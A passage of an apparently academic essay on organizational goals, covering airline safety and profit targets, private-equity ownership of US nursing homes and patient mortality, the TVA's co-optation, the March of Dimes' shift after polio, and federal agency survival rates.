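Unprofitable airlines might also have sold aircraft to raise cash, but that does not easily explain which aircraft they sold. The less profitable airlines were most inclined to sell a model when its press coverage was at its worst, which is a bad time to get a good price. Profitable airlines were generally safer, so they may also have had less to fix, although comparing airlines with similar safety records should remove some of that difference.

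The finding fills a gap in the theory of sequential attention. *Content and process* points out that research in this area assumes a stable, uncontested order of priority among goals. Unless we know that order beforehand, we can explain any decision by saying that the goal it served must have come first. Gaba and Greve's rule can be proved wrong, because it predicts which goal will take priority when an airline misses both targets.

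### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was very close to its target. For every 10% that profit differed from the target in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. If the effect compounds, an airline 30% above or below its target would have about 20% fewer accidents than one exactly on target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

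Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to reach a target. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), he said that an airline far from its target puts less emphasis on "getting the company over the financial hump". A small saving can let an airline reach a target that is 1% away, but not one that is 40% away. Madsen also stressed that the effects were small. By one estimate he cited, a passenger could fly every day for about 36,000 years before dying in a crash.

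The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Top managers decide whether to replace a fleet, and they know what another crash could do to the company. Accidents also depend on thousands of smaller decisions about inspections, training and schedules. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve suggests that people lower down may cut costs in ways that slightly reduce safety, because they don't see all the consequences and aren't responsible for the company's survival. Top managers may suspect this and replace aircraft partly to make up for it. If so, the same airline spends heavily on safety in one decision and cuts spending on it in others, as one would expect of a coalition.

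Although both studies measured profit against a target, neither confirms the other, because an airline that replaces more aircraft after a crash does not necessarily have fewer accidents afterwards. The evidence on accidents is also inconsistent. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. This fits Madsen's pattern for airlines well above their targets, but not his finding that those far below were also safer. Madsen thinks earlier studies contradicted one another because they tested for a straight-line relationship between profit and accidents, when the real relationship has a peak. Testing Greve's explanation would require following maintenance budgets and fleet decisions at the same airlines as their profits changed.

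### Other firms with several goals

Insurance companies give clearer evidence of sequential attention. Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, proposed that managers want their company to be both profitable and about as large as comparable ones. He found that general insurers grew more when they were below this size target, especially if they had already met their performance goals, as one would expect if managers deal with profit first and size second.

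A firm that cared only about profit might also try to catch up with larger rivals if size lowered its costs, and it could more easily afford to grow after a good year. Greve's result is therefore stronger evidence that firms pursue goals in turn than that managers value size for its own sake.

Having more goals does seem to make a firm worse at each one. Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance*, compared the objectives and results of French manufacturing firms. A firm did better on a measure when it made that measure an objective, and worse the more other objectives it had. But they also found that setting several objectives helped by pushing managers to deal with trade-offs they might otherwise have ignored.

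*Content and process* reports that extra objectives hurt results on market share, costs and exports, but not on revenue or profit margins. The argument that competition eliminates firms with several goals depends on the extra goals making firms less profitable, and margins in these firms did not measurably suffer.

How a firm divides the work also matters. Texas McCombs' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* advises companies that want both social and financial results to keep the two together when one activity produces both, and to set up specialized units when they require different activities and skills. The Strategic Management Society's article *Moving from Purpose to Objectives to Performance* (2026) describes a computer model that compares firms that divide the objectives among several managers with firms in which every manager pursues all of them. The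 researchers suspected that sharing the objectives could produce better results under some conditions, which they call the "common purpose advantage". If they are right, a firm that relies on local decisions to avoid conflict may sometimes get worse results.

Having several goals can also make managers harder to hold to account, because a manager who has missed one target can point to another that he met. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Managers Who Wear Many Hats Be Trusted* suggests more formal performance reviews as a remedy, because they make it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. This agency problem would be smaller in a firm with one measurable goal, which gives owners a reason to prefer such a firm even if they care about several things themselves.

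A firm's goals may be hard to infer from its results. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (Albert and Csaszar, June 2026) simulated firms that cared about both financial and social performance. Firms with the same preferences ended up with different combinations of the two, depending on the rule they used to search for improvements. Two airlines with different safety records may therefore value safety equally and differ only in how they search for improvements.

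### Is survival the single goal?

Gaba and Greve's result also fits a simpler account, in which airlines have one goal, survival, and pursue safety and profit only as far as they serve it. Gaba and Greve describe survival as the ultimate objective. *Goal Hierarchies* (2026) makes the related point that most research on multiple goals deals with goals that have no clear ranking, whereas in many firms one goal is a means to another and has to come first in time. Managers may therefore work on the first goal without valuing it for its own sake.

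But an airline interested only in profit could behave the same way. Suppose selling a suspect model costs $3 million and cuts the chance of another crash from 2% to 1%. A crash would cost a strong airline $100 million in lost bookings. It would put a weak airline out of business, and the owners would lose a company worth $500 million. The expected benefit of selling is 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million for the strong airline and 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million for the weak one. Only the weak airline should sell, although both care only about money.

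If the weak airline is worth only $200 million, the expected benefit falls to $2 million and its owners should keep the aircraft. So pursuing profit and pursuing survival lead to different decisions when a company is close to collapse and has little value left to protect. An airline whose main goal was survival would still sell, and so might managers who expect to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. The published comparison of more and less profitable airlines does not look at such companies separately.

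Neither account allows for managers caring about passengers for their own sake, and the fleet sales do not show whether they do. If managers did care, one might expect rich airlines to respond more strongly to an accident, because they can better afford to. Regulation also makes safety spending harder to interpret, because an airline has to meet the regulator's standards to keep flying and would spend money on safety even if its staff cared only about profit.

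Japanese shipbuilders offer a more direct test of whether survival explains everything. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) studied 11 listed companies from 1974 to 1995, using their decisions to expand factories as a measure of risk-taking. Expansion is risky because demand for ships fluctuates sharply and an unneeded shipyard is hard to get rid of. When small companies fell further below their performance targets, they took fewer risks. Large companies either took more risks or did not change.

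Audia and Greve explain this by where managers focus their attention. When results are below target, managers concentrate on whichever is closer, the target or the point at which the company fails. Suppose that two companies aim for a return of 10% and earn 4%. The small one would fail at 2%, while the large one has enough resources to survive until its return falls to −10%. The small company is closer to failure, so its managers become cautious, while the large one is closer to its target, so its managers are willing to take risks to reach it. The small companies may also have had less money to expand with, so their caution is weaker evidence than the behaviour of the large ones.

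If survival were the only goal, a large company would have no obvious reason to take more risk because it had missed a profit target. Madsen's findings on accidents are also hard to explain by survival alone. He found the most accidents at airlines just short of their annual target, which are usually in no danger of failing. The target seems to influence people in the company even when survival is not at stake. And a firm whose main goal was survival would keep its earnings, as in Dutta and Radner's model, whereas many companies pay large dividends in good years.

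The COVID-19 pandemic threatened the survival of almost every airline, with industry losses on the scale of $100 billion. Greve (2025), in *Airline Responses to the COVID-19 Collapse*, argues that such a crisis reduces a many-sided problem to a single one. Managers could set aside the medical and political questions and look for earlier collapses in demand. But airlines drew on past experience differently for actions they could reverse, such as storing aircraft, than for actions they could not easily reverse, such as selling them. Greve takes this as a sign that managers were still thinking about their position after the crisis. They may have been thinking about future profits, but they were not only trying to save cash as quickly as possible.

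Survival therefore seems to work mostly as a limit. It dominates decisions when failure is close, and some organizations come to treat it as their main purpose, but it does not determine how an airline in no danger should divide its money among mechanics, pilots, new routes and shareholders. Owners can influence that division by deciding which results count as failures. *A behavioral theory of Leviathan Inc* (2024) argues that governments that own companies care more about steady results than about beating competitors, and that managers of these companies therefore interpret a shortfall differently from managers of private ones.

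## Nursing homes under private equity: owners who press for one goal

Private equity firms are less patient than the owners of the grocery chains, who put up with pricing habits that probably cost them millions. These firms raise money from investors, buy companies largely with debt, change how managers run them and usually sell them within three to seven years. Since the 1990s they have bought well over a thousand American nursing homes. These buyouts show what happens when owners deliberately push an organization toward profit in a business whose customers are old, ill and often unable to complain.

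### Why owners have to press

In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another by contract. He answered that using a market has costs. A nursing home that hired nurses by the task would have to find one and agree on a price every time a patient rang a bell. It is cheaper to pay a nurse a wage to follow instructions, within limits. A firm grows until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying it from outside.

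As March observed, such a contract leaves employees room to pursue their own aims. Michael Jensen and William Meckling built the standard theory of the agency problem on this difficulty in "Theory of the Firm" (1976). Suppose the founder of a nursing home spends $100,000 of its money on a car. The car costs him the full $100,000 if he owns the whole company but only $10,000 if he has sold 90% of the shares, so he is more likely to buy it after selling. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept audits and spending limits. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the cost of such precautions plus the remaining waste. Like Cyert and March, they warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions.

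A buyout should reduce agency costs. A single owner replaces many scattered shareholders and watches the managers closely because it receives most of the benefit of doing so. It also usually gives the managers shares, so that waste costs them money too. However, *Managers’ Compensation in a Mixed Ownership Industry*, a paper on nursing homes, notes that managers with large stakes have more influence over the company and may use that influence to raise their own pay.

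Debt adds pressure. If a home earns $1 million a year and owes $800,000 in interest, its manager has $200,000 left to spend on anything else, and lenders can take the company if it misses a payment. In Cyert and March's terms, debt removes the organizational slack that lets departments with different aims get along.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people who run the fund earn most of their money from a 20% share of the profit on each company they sell. This gives them a strong incentive to change the companies they buy, since a company that carries on as before is usually a failure for them.

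### Jensen's case for one objective

Jensen (2001) later argued in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension, so a firm needs a single objective to behave purposefully. A manager told to increase profit, patient safety and staff morale can't tell how much of one to give up for another. Jensen proposed that every firm maximize its total market value.

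The logical part of this argument supports coherence but not a single goal, since the manufacturer that valued both profit and safety also compared its options on a single scale. To argue that the scale should be market value, Jensen claimed that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximizes its value, provided that there are no monopolies, all goods have prices, and firms' actions have no unpriced effects on other people.

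Nursing homes are far from meeting those conditions. Gupta and colleagues report that the government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that do not depend on the quality of care. Patients tend to choose a home nearby and have trouble judging its quality. An owner who maximizes market value therefore has a reason to spend less on whatever neither patients nor the government can see.

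### What happened to patients

Gupta and colleagues followed 4.2 million patients who entered for-profit nursing homes between 2005 and 2016, mostly for a few weeks of recovery after a hospital stay. All had Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the about 12,400 homes in the data through 128 deals.

Simply comparing death rates before and after a buyout would be misleading, because the homes took healthier patients afterwards, including fewer with dementia. The researchers therefore used distance, calculating how much farther each patient was from the nearest private equity home than from the nearest home with another kind of owner. When this difference was five miles smaller, the patient was 2.6 percentage points more likely to go to a private equity home. Patients with small and large differences were almost identical in age, sex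 and health, so distance worked roughly like a lottery for which kind of home they entered. The researchers also compared each home with itself before the buyout, and with other homes in the same region and year.

In the simple comparison, patients were 0.3 percentage points more likely to die during their stay or in the 90 days after it, an increase of about 2%. With the distance method, the increase was about 2 percentage points, or 11%. The 11% figure, which Gupta and colleagues kept in the version they published in 2024, implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

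The homes showed no sign of getting worse before the buyouts. The result also held for large chains that stayed the same size, so growth does not explain it. But private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to other homes. The harm was also uneven, and the patients most inclined to avoid private equity homes seem to have done slightly better if they went to one.

After a buyout, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who give most of the bedside care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, who have the most training, worked about 10% more. This fits the finding that deaths rose by 14% among lower-risk patients but only 8% among higher-risk ones. A lower-risk patient, such as one recovering from a hip operation, mostly needs bedside care, including help with walking and preventing infection.

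Even so, staffing cuts explain only a small part of the increase in deaths. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the lost hours of bedside care would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the total effect. Longer stays may have contributed. Medicare pays the full cost of the first 20 days, and patients in private equity homes were 4 percentage points more likely to stay beyond day 15.

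Medicare also paid more. The distance method shows an 8% increase in the bill for each stay.

### Studies that found less harm

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Gupta and colleagues cite Huang and Bowblis, who also used distance in a study of five chains in Ohio and found little decline in the quality of care for long-term residents, though they did not examine deaths. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which private equity homes did as well as or better than others during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies and linked private equity to more violations of care standards, more hospitalizations and more deaths, but also to improvements in some care processes. They reported a shift toward less skilled staff, whereas Gupta and colleagues found more registered nurses.

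Local competition may explain some of the disagreement. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, compared 1,001 homes that private equity firms bought with 4,461 similar for-profit homes. They measured how much care a home provided by valuing each hour of nursing at a standard wage. On average, buyouts had almost no effect on the value of this care. It rose by $2.08 per patient per day, or 3.4%, in the most competitive third of local markets, but did not rise in the other two thirds. The pattern held among homes that changed hands in the same deal, so it does not merely reflect different buyers choosing different places.

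Government rates leave nursing homes little room to compete on price, so homes have to attract patients with better care. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that private equity managers respond more strongly to competition than other managers do, improving care where patients have alternatives and taking advantage of patients who have none. But their measure of care leaves out much of what matters to patients, and it relies on staffing figures that homes report themselves for the weeks before an inspection.

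### When a bonus makes the work worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why employers so often pay a flat wage instead of paying for the results they want. Most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some of them much better than others. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A bonus for one task gets them to work more in total but draws effort away from the other tasks.

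Imagine a care worker who runs therapy sessions, which her employer can count, and looks after patients at the bedside, which it can't. For a flat wage she spends 20 hours a week on each. If the home offers a bonus for each hour of therapy, she responds like this:

therapy hours = 20 + 4/3 × bonus in dollars

bedside hours = 20 − 2/3 × bonus in dollars

An hour of therapy is worth $30 to the patients and earns the home $30. An hour of bedside care is worth $80 to the patients but earns the home only $20, because few families can tell whether it happened.

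| Bonus per therapy hour | Therapy hours | Bedside hours | Weekly value to patients | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| $6 | 28 | 16 | $2,120 | $1,160 |
| $12 | 36 | 12 | $2,040 | $1,320 |

With the $12 bonus, she works eight more hours a week, and her patients are worse off. For every bedside hour they lose, worth $80, they gain two hours of therapy, together worth $60. An owner who wanted what was best for patients would pay her a flat wage.

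An owner who wanted only money would pay the bonus. The home can lower the worker's basic wage to offset most of it, so it ends up paying only for her extra effort. She needs almost nothing to make up for the first additional hour of therapy and $12 for the last, so the 16 additional hours cost the home about 0.5 × 12 × 16 = $96 and bring in another $320. Weak incentives therefore appeal only to an owner who loses something when the unmeasured work suffers.

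Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain a contrast in fast food. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen lowers the value of his own business. An employed manager doesn't bear that loss, so a large bonus might lead him to neglect the kitchen. A private equity fund owns the business but plans to sell it within a few years, so neglect costs the fund money only if the next buyer notices.

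Until 2019, Medicare's payments rewarded extra minutes of physical therapy, much like the bonus in the example. The government also created a strong incentive in December 2008, when it began rating nursing homes from one to five stars. The formula counted registered nurses' hours twice, once on their own and once in the total for all nursing staff. It gave practical nurses no more credit than nursing assistants, who cost less. Gandhi and colleagues found that, compared with similar homes, private equity homes increased registered nurses' hours by 17.2% and reduced practical nurses' hours by 5.2%.

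They also improved more on inspections and on the health measures that counted toward the stars, so the response was not merely cosmetic. But Gupta and colleagues found that ratings for meeting care standards fell slightly after buyouts. The two studies may disagree because they cover different deals and years and use different comparison groups.

### Whose goal was it?

The buyouts probably came closest to unifying the owners' aims. The fund's managers and investors all wanted a high return within a few years. The homes' managers also began to make decisions more consistent with profit, as their response to competition and to the star ratings shows, but they may still have cared about other things. A manager who worries about his patients may make the same cuts if he would otherwise miss an interest payment and lose his job.

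The owners changed how many nurses were on duty and what training they had. In Coase's terms, they used their right to give instructions. There is no evidence that the nurses came to care more about profit, but these changes affect patients whatever the nurses want. A nursing assistant with too many patients may neglect some of them even though she wants to look after them all.

Regulators did not settle on one goal either. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a partisan report by the Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff, recounts how the Biden administration set minimum staffing levels in 2024, Congress delayed them in 2025 and the Trump administration then eliminated them. *After nursing home crises, states target private equity's role* (Vollers, 2026) reports that several states have begun to regulate private equity in nursing homes, most recently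 Connecticut. Regulators often can't tell who owns a home. PESP (2025), a group critical of private equity, puts private equity's share of nursing homes at anywhere from 5 to 13% because ownership is so hard to trace.

Private equity owners sought returns for their funds rather than profit for the nursing home itself. Gupta and colleagues found that buyouts did not change the homes' net income. But rent rose by about 77%, interest payments more than tripled, and the management fees that homes paid to their owners also rose. A fund can sell a home's buildings, pass the money to its investors and leave the home to pay rent. Fees and rent count as costs in the home's accounts, even when they are part of how the fund makes its money.

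The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to rent them, and it went bankrupt in 2018 because it could not pay its rent and interest. A company whose goal was its own survival, or its own long-run profit, would have had little reason to accept this arrangement. The fund came much closer to being a single-goal maximizer than the company it owned. It could make money even if the company failed, while residents had more to lose. Stanford FSI's *When Healthcare Providers Go Bankrupt, Patients Pay the Price* describes research by the economist Adrienne Sabety, who found that staff turnover rose in bankrupt nursing homes and that new residents were more likely to be in hospital 30 days later.

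### Did the earlier owners want anything else?

Buyouts could have replaced several goals with one only if the earlier owners had several. Gupta and colleagues studied only for-profit homes, because nonprofit ones may have other objectives, so their results compare private equity with other owners who also sought profit.

Some earlier owners may have felt bound by an unwritten bargain to give decent care at a reasonable cost in return for public money. New owners who had made no such promise could ignore it. But an owner might keep the bargain either because he believes in it or because a good reputation brings in patients for decades. In the second case, he wants profit as much as the private equity fund does but is willing to wait longer for it.

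The staffing figures suggest that some earlier managers were simply less disciplined. If they had been giving patients more care than was profitable, new owners should have cut staffing most where competition was weak. In the least competitive markets, total staffing hardly changed, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a cut of about $1.60 per patient per day. In the most competitive markets, the new owners increased staffing, so their predecessors had probably overlooked a chance to make money by improving care. Gandhi and colleagues compare this to the inertia of the grocery chains.

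The deaths are harder to attribute to better discipline. Patients lost something that staffing hours mostly do not measure. The earlier owners had provided it, whether out of concern, habit or regard for their reputation, but the new owners had no use for it.

According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute, earlier research found that nonprofit nursing homes gave better care than for-profit homes. But an owner who can't keep the savings has little reason to cut costs, a point that *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, makes about public owners. Better care in nonprofit homes may therefore reflect weak incentives as much as concern for patients as a separate goal. Nonprofit homes also don't do better everywhere. In Australia, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (2026)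 found that residents of both nonprofit and for-profit homes were more likely to go to hospital than residents of government homes, though in some regions death rates were lowest in nonprofit homes.

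## The Tennessee Valley Authority and the March of Dimes: when an organization's goals change

Private equity funds bought nursing homes and changed what they did. The goals of government agencies and charities also change, even though nobody can buy them in that way. Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South, and the TVA gave up part of its conservation programme to keep powerful local allies. The March of Dimes began as a charity to fight polio and took up birth defects once a vaccine had brought polio under control.

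Goal displacement is sociologists' term for what happens when a means, such as rules, targets or survival, replaces an organization's stated purpose. In goal succession, an organization adopts a new purpose after achieving the old one or finding that it can't. Both matter here because an organization has to survive to achieve almost anything. If means tend to turn into ends, then parties, charities and ministries with very different purposes might all come to pursue the same goal, their own survival.

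### Party officials and their jobs

The classic account of goal displacement is the sociologist Robert Michels's study of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD), the largest and richest socialist party in the world before the First World War. The party was officially revolutionary and democratic, but Michels, who had been an active member, concluded that its paid officials ran it and had become conservative.

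Michels argues in *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book on political parties, that ten thousand members can't meet to debate every decision, so they choose delegates. At first the members control their delegates closely. An Italian league of farm workers would not let its representative negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member, and some early English unions chose delegates by lot. But the work came to require legal knowledge and skill in public speaking, so the movement began to train professionals. Of 141 students at the SPD's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the party or the unions, 49 found jobs there straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour.

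An official who lost his post faced the same return to manual labour. Members could vote officials out but seldom did, because the officials knew more than the members and controlled the party's newspapers. In some towns the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress. Michels summed up the process as "Who says organization, says oligarchy".

Rule by officials does not by itself change a party's goal, so Michels also needed to claim that people who depend on the party for a living will put its survival ahead of its programme. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Michels later used this claim to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the war in 1914, even though their principles required them to. The parties depended on the national state for their existence. The German government had outlawed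 the SPD's organizations from 1878 to 1890 and could have done so again.

The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected in a 1910 letter that leaders are sometimes more revolutionary than their followers, and that their economic interests may not conflict. Drochon cites later research suggesting that ordinary SPD members wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If so, the officials who quietly dropped the revolution were doing what the members wanted. Michels also knew the party mainly from Marburg, a university town where many members were craftsmen and printers who may have deferred to academics more than factory workers in Berlin did. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) nevertheless accepts that professional officials tend to gain control of large parties. The evidence that officials took control of the SPD is stronger than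 the evidence that they replaced its goal with survival.

### Rules that become ends

The sociologist Robert Merton described a form of goal displacement that need not benefit anyone. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he argued that a bureaucracy works only if its officials apply the rules reliably. Promotion by seniority and secure pensions reward them for doing so. The pressure to conform is usually stronger than the work requires, just as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Officials come to value the rules in themselves and apply them even in unusual cases that their writers never imagined, where the habits that generally make an office efficient make it inefficient.

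Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied in 1927 for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled on an American ship, as a member of an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed.

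No official earned more or kept his job by turning Balchen away. Merton thought it too easy to blame such behaviour on vested interests, since officials also take pride in their routines and resent outsiders who change them. The bureau may not even have lost sight of its purpose. It explained that treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question over which it had no authority. But if rules do become ends, the ends differ from office to office. A naturalization bureau comes to value residence rules and an army comes to value drill, so their goals drift in different directions rather than converging on one.

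### The TVA's bargain with the colleges

Merton's student Philip Selznick studied in detail how an organization's search for support can change its policies. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) drew on fieldwork inside the agency during the Second World War.

The TVA had many duties, including flood control, electricity, fertilizer production and the conservation of soil and forests. It also had many opponents. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes how the government's Wilson Dam on the Tennessee River had stood idle through the 1920s while private power companies and supporters of public ownership fought over it. The companies kept fighting in court after the TVA took over the dam. The agency was also a newcomer from Washington with the power to force families off land it wanted to flood. Its leaders responded with a "grass-roots" policy of working through the region's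 existing institutions.

The TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent advisers to farmers in every county. The advisers tested and promoted the TVA's fertilizer on demonstration farms. They also had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which prosperous farmers had the most influence.

Selznick called the arrangement co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions so that they stop being a threat to it. He distinguished the formal kind, in which outsiders share responsibility but not power, from the informal kind, in which they gain real influence. The TVA's dealings with local residents' associations were mostly formal. The colleges gained real influence, and Selznick traced several policies to it:

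| Policy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Land around reservoirs | The TVA had planned to own a wide strip for conservation and recreation. It cut its purchases because the farm interests opposed public ownership. |
| Soil conservation | The TVA resisted the federal Soil Conservation Service, a rival of the extension services, and kept to its own demonstration farms. |
| Rural poverty | The TVA sided against the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenant farmers and which the Farm Bureau wanted to abolish. |
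| Who received help | Demonstration farms mostly went to better-off farmers, and the programme left out the region's Black agricultural colleges. |

In return, the colleges and the Farm Bureau defended the TVA, including its electricity programme, in Washington. Selznick concluded that the agency had protected itself at the expense of some of the purposes the government had created it to serve.

The TVA compromised over reservoir land but took great risks for public electricity, so the bargain does not show that survival had become its goal. The quickest way to make the agency safe would have been to settle with the power companies, its most dangerous enemies. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, wanted to cooperate with them, but the other two directors, David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan, outvoted him. The quarrel grew so bitter that, in Invention & Technology's account, it endangered the agency.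 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the chairman in 1938.

Later work also questions whether the TVA's goals changed as much as Selznick thought. *Power Plays*, by the sociologist Richard Colignon, re-examines his study and attributes the agency's early development to conflicts within Roosevelt's New Deal, networks of policymakers and ruthless domination. On this account, the TVA may never have had a single set of purposes for outsiders to corrupt. Harcourt Morgan's career also suggests this. He had led the University of Tennessee and its college of agriculture before he joined the board, so the colleges had an ally among the directors from the start and did not have to capture the farm programme from outside. Lilienthal cared most about electricity and Morgan about farming, and by voting together each got much of what he wanted. March described this kind of bargaining over policy in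 firms.

Local support did not become an end in itself either. The TVA grew into the country's largest electric utility, and by the mid-1970s, according to American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be*, its opponents had changed from outside power companies to farmers, electricity customers and owners of strip-mined land in its own region. By then it financed its power stations from electricity sales and its own bonds, so it had less need of their support.

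### A charity that had achieved its purpose

The March of Dimes had no such list of duties. Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio, announced the new charity in September 1937. His statement, in the National Archives' *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis* (1937), focuses on the spread of the epidemics and the "constantly increasing accumulation of ruined lives". The lawyer Basil O'Connor led the foundation and mobilized volunteers to help pay for vaccine research, according to Post-Polio Health International's *Basil O'Connor*. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. Recorded polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

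The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers while this was happening. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, his book *The Volunteers* (1957) raised the question of where people's energy and devotion go once their job is done. The next year, the foundation added birth defects and arthritis to its work. March of Dimes dates its programmes on birth defects, premature birth and low birthweight from 1958.

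In *Modern Organizations* (1964), Amitai Etzioni retold the story and gave the standard explanation of why the foundation did not close. Its national network of volunteers and its experienced leaders and staff had all lost their purpose at once. If it had closed, the staff would have lost their jobs and the volunteers would have lost work they enjoyed. No owner stood to gain from closing the foundation, and no government department could order it to close.

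People who cared only about sick children might also have kept the foundation open, because a working charity is hard to rebuild. Suppose the foundation could raise $30 million a year to fight birth defects. If it closed, its donors might give $20 million of that to other children's charities and keep the rest. Staying open would then bring sick children another $10 million a year. If the donors would instead give the full $30 million to other children's charities, and those charities would spend it equally well, closing would hurt the staff and volunteers but not the children.

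The foundation's supporters relied on this argument. One local appeal called the foundation a ready-made winner that could now take on birth defects and arthritis. The new causes also resembled polio, since they too involved disabling conditions, medical research and appeals to parents. Members who cared about disabled children would be expected to choose such causes, but the similarity would also have helped to keep donors. The foundation did not abandon polio, and decades later it was helping doctors write guidelines for treating the disease's late effects.

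The March of Dimes is still the best evidence in these cases that an organization can come to value its own survival. Its members could have closed it when its work was done, but they kept it and changed its purpose. That choice would have shown how much they valued survival for its own sake only if another charity could clearly have done better with their money.

### How often agencies survive

Scholars can study goal succession only in organizations that survived to adopt a new goal. To learn whether survival is normal, they need a list that includes the organizations that closed.

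In an early study, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 (15%) of the 175 US federal agencies he examined from 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had disappeared by the end of 1997. Lewis's article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

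Most of the difference probably comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, and the agencies already running in 1923 had mostly survived their riskiest years. Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts work.

This choice can make a large difference. Imagine a government that creates ten agencies a year for a century. Five of each year's ten close after five years, and the other five last forever. At the end of the century, it has 500 permanent agencies and 25 temporary ones. A researcher who lists these 525 and comes back 50 years later will find that fewer than 5% have closed. Another who follows every agency from its creation will find that half close.

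Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the main executive departments, and these agencies may be safer from abolition than independent ones. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of his agencies performed core functions of the state, which a government is less likely to give up.

Lewis's rate depends partly on what he counted as a closure. He counted an agency as closed if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to take over the remaining duties. The Bureau of Mines closed more completely in the same year, and over 1,200 people lost their jobs. On the other hand, agencies founded in the 1990s had little time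 to close before Lewis stopped counting, so more than 59% of his agencies will eventually close.

The TVA was created at a time when new federal organizations were unusually short-lived. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations from Roosevelt's first term and found that only 16, including the TVA, still existed in 2007. More than half had lasted 12 years or less. The relief agencies, which the government set up to help people through the Depression, lasted about eight years on average. Unlike the March of Dimes, they had no chance to find another purpose, because they could not decide for themselves whether to continue. Yet 11 organizations that began with a fixed closing date lasted about 22 years on average, so some temporary bodies do find ways to stay.

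### Survival, drift or capture?

A high closure rate weakens the argument that selection pressure fills a government with agencies devoted to preserving themselves. Selection would have that effect only if the agencies that tried hardest to survive were the ones that did. A high closure rate doesn't show that agencies are indifferent to survival, since their staff may have fought hard and lost.

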